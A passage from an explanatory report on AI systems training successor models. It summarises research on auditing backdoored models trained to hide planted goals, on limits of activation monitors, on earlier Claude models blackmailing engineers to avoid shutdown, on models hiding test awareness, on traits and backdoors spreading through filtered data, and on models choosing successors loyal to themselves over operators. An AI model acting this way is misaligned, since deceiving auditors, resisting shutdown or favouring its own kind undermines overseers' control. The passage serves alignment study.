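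In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI system as the investigator. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

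| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many texts for the target to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many chats in which the target writes the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many opening words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of 50 test conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
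| Shifting the target's activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents. The tool lost most of its advantage on models that were trained on sample conversations and then trained, by the more effective method, not to confess. Tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one of the easier groups but did little for models trained on conversations. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence, but the investigator ignored it, mistook it for noise or drew no conclusion from it.

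These rates can be compared with the worked decision, in which the creator needed to be about 85 percent sure of its successor. Suppose it is 80 percent sure before an audit that never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58 percent of unfaithful successors and finds nothing, the creator's confidence should rise to

0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.42),

or about 90 percent, and it should hand over. With a detection rate of 35.5 percent, its confidence reaches 86 percent, which is barely enough, and with 22.3 percent it stays just below the threshold.

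Real audits would probably do worse than this calculation suggests. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an audit would raise a false alarm. A creator with ten guesses would still have to find out which, if any, was correct. A more capable successor might also hide its goal better. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger investigator might use the same tools better.

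### What a network's activity reveals

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into understandable parts and fully explain how those parts produce behaviour. As Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), a complete explanation has proved hard to reach, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. This work is urgent partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

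Translating activations into ordinary language has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to recover the activations from that description alone. Both score well when the recovered activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them. The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, but in tests the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

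Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases in which the model thought it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other means, such as varying the prompt. The method is useful against a successor that behaves well only when tested, because the creator can see when the successor recognised a test. It also helped AI investigators find misbehaviour planted in a model, in some cases without that model's training data.

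The two translating models start as copies of the network they describe. If that network is untrustworthy, the creator is relying on modified copies of it to report on it. Training limits this problem because a description that leaves out too much makes the activations hard to recover, but omitting a small detail about a rare situation might barely affect the recovery.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron, a small unit whose output the network combines with others, before and after further training. This helps an investigator find what the further training added. They also tested methods meant to make a network forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most seem to hide the knowledge without removing it. A creator that tries to train a bad goal out of its successor could likewise believe the goal is gone when it is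 only hidden.

Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its models on tools that translate activations into written descriptions, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A description that mentions a plan to deceive is a good reason to investigate, but finding no mention of one is much weaker evidence that no plan exists, because nobody can yet show that the descriptions cover everything that affects what a network does.

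### AI systems as trainers

A creator that can't fully check the result has to rely more on how it trains its successor. People still decide which models to release, but AI systems now do part of the creator's work. They generate training data, evaluate intermediate versions and help steer training runs, as Hao and Ho note in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026). Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents had worked on correcting ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models through further training. It expects that this work could soon become practical to automate, but it has not tested whether the improvements last when a model is then trained extensively on other tasks.

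*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the trainer and the trained model are versions of the same system. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. To correct this, the researchers had Claude write training conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude then compared each conversation with part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why, and rewrote the answer to fit.

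Claude Sonnet 4 produced this data, and the researchers used it to train a version of the same model. They preferred Sonnet 4 to the larger Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. The trained model misbehaved in about 1 percent of test scenarios, compared with 19 percent when the researchers left out the final rewriting. So a flawed model can help to train one that behaves better than itself, at least if it has a written standard and time to revise. That is encouraging for a creator, though here people chose the standard and measured the result.

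### How far trained values reach

Kutasov and colleagues also compared kinds of training data, using three scenarios that could lead a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
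| The same kind of example, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these examples with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test could be made to improve results on the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this dangerous because the training removes the symptom that would have revealed the problem. The advice data looked much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives an opinion. Training on it achieved the same test result with one twenty-eighth as much text and did best in the broader audits.

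Training on texts that contain no instructions to the model also helped. In one experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In other experiments, similar gains lasted through a later stage of training that rewarded good behaviour.

However, the models did not show these values consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training may therefore have taught the network how a certain character behaves without making it always play that character. In December, Lindsey was less optimistic than the May results might suggest,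 saying that this kind of training often fails to generalize and that attempts to shape Claude's character have tended to change its behavior in only a narrow range of situations.

For a creator, the advice experiment is the best evidence that training can generalize beyond the cases it covers, but it only tested scenarios that researchers could write down. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out other scenarios in which the model would take catastrophic actions on its own.

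### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trainer can also pass on dispositions that nobody put into the data deliberately. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they repeated:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
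2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found this only where teacher and student came from the same base model, and they gave a mathematical reason. Suppose that both start from the same weights, and that the teacher's trait amounts to a small change d in them. On any set of inputs, including lists of numbers, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how sensitive each output is to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, its first step changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

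d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. So the student's weights move towards the teacher's unless the trait has no effect at all on the numbers. If the two models started from different weights, the gap between them is no longer d, and the argument fails.

Some later experiments are consistent with this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the language models OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, Qwen students named cats 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent without the training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that teacher and student need the same internal links between a preference and the numbers it happens to make more likely, and that only a shared starting point provides them.

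Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They trained students under many settings and counted those that developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every comparable student of an unbiased teacher. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small language models. The last column shows the typical increase in the counted students' probability of naming that animal.

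| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |

Some transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo. Sharing everything had by far the largest effect, but the role of the starting weights alone is less clear. They mattered a good deal in Pythia, but in OLMo, models sharing only the starting weights showed slightly less transfer than models sharing only the training text. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer between different models is also possible when the teacher answers a wide range of questions.

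The teacher passes on its preference partly through how often it uses each number. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random, with the same frequencies as in the teacher's output. These lists still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the preference in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A filter that looks for mentions of animals could not catch this transfer.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with a common shortcut called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the instructions in the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when given none, compared with 9 percent for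 the untrained model. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so transfer doesn't require LoRA.

Traits more important than a favourite animal can also pass in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students acquired a new ability from text filtered to remove anything related to it, and back doors also passed from teacher to student. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), teachers that preferred some demographic groups over others labelled data for unrelated tasks. Students trained on those labels took on the teacher's preference in every combination of teacher, task and student tested.

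A creator that trains an edited copy of itself on its own outputs is close to the case in which traits transfer most strongly. It may pass on a flaw that appears nowhere in the training data, much as Thompson's compiler passed on a back door that appeared nowhere in the source code. This effect also weakens Salib's argument that an AI would avoid building a successor because it could not find its own goal among its weights. The AI might pass on part of its goal without finding it. But transfer varies so much with the trait, the training method and the wording of the instructions that an AI could hardly rely on it to give its successor exactly the same goal.

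### What a model would choose for its successor

Hao and Ho studied dispositions that a model might pass on by choice. They trained versions of five openly available models to give different answers about what "I" refers to when the model uses it, such as its weights, its goal or the process now running. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements. The researchers then described a situation in which the model had built a more capable successor and would be retired. The model could train the successor as a continuation of itself, as a separate agent that puts the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate agent that follows the operator.

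| What the model takes itself to be | Continuation of itself | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The process now running | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its family of models | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The shift is large only where a successor could count as the same "I". A new model has different weights and runs as a new process, but it can belong to the same family or have the same goal. As noted earlier, goals such as "paper clips that I make" turn an agent's copies into its competitors. The opposite happens if "I" refers to something that copies share, because the agent then has a reason to favour them.

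In a second scenario, the models could adjust a successor's training data, which was split equally among examples of six ideas of what "I" means. The trained models raised the share for their own idea to half of the data in 67 to 88 percent of answers. A third scenario tested whether the models were only spreading a belief about themselves. A model that identified with its goal, for example, could keep or replace that goal in the successor, and could include or omit training about the successor's identity. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences let the successor keep what they identified with in 94 to 98 percent of answers, usually with the identity training. The untrained models, asked about their preferences, chose in much the same way, so the new training did not cause this pattern.

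All these results come from multiple-choice answers about imagined situations, with one training run for each version, and nobody built the successors that the models chose. Even so, the untrained models' strong preference for the operator changed after training on at most a few hundred thousand words of neutral statements about identity. A company that describes its model's identity in the training data could unintentionally affect how that model would act as a creator.
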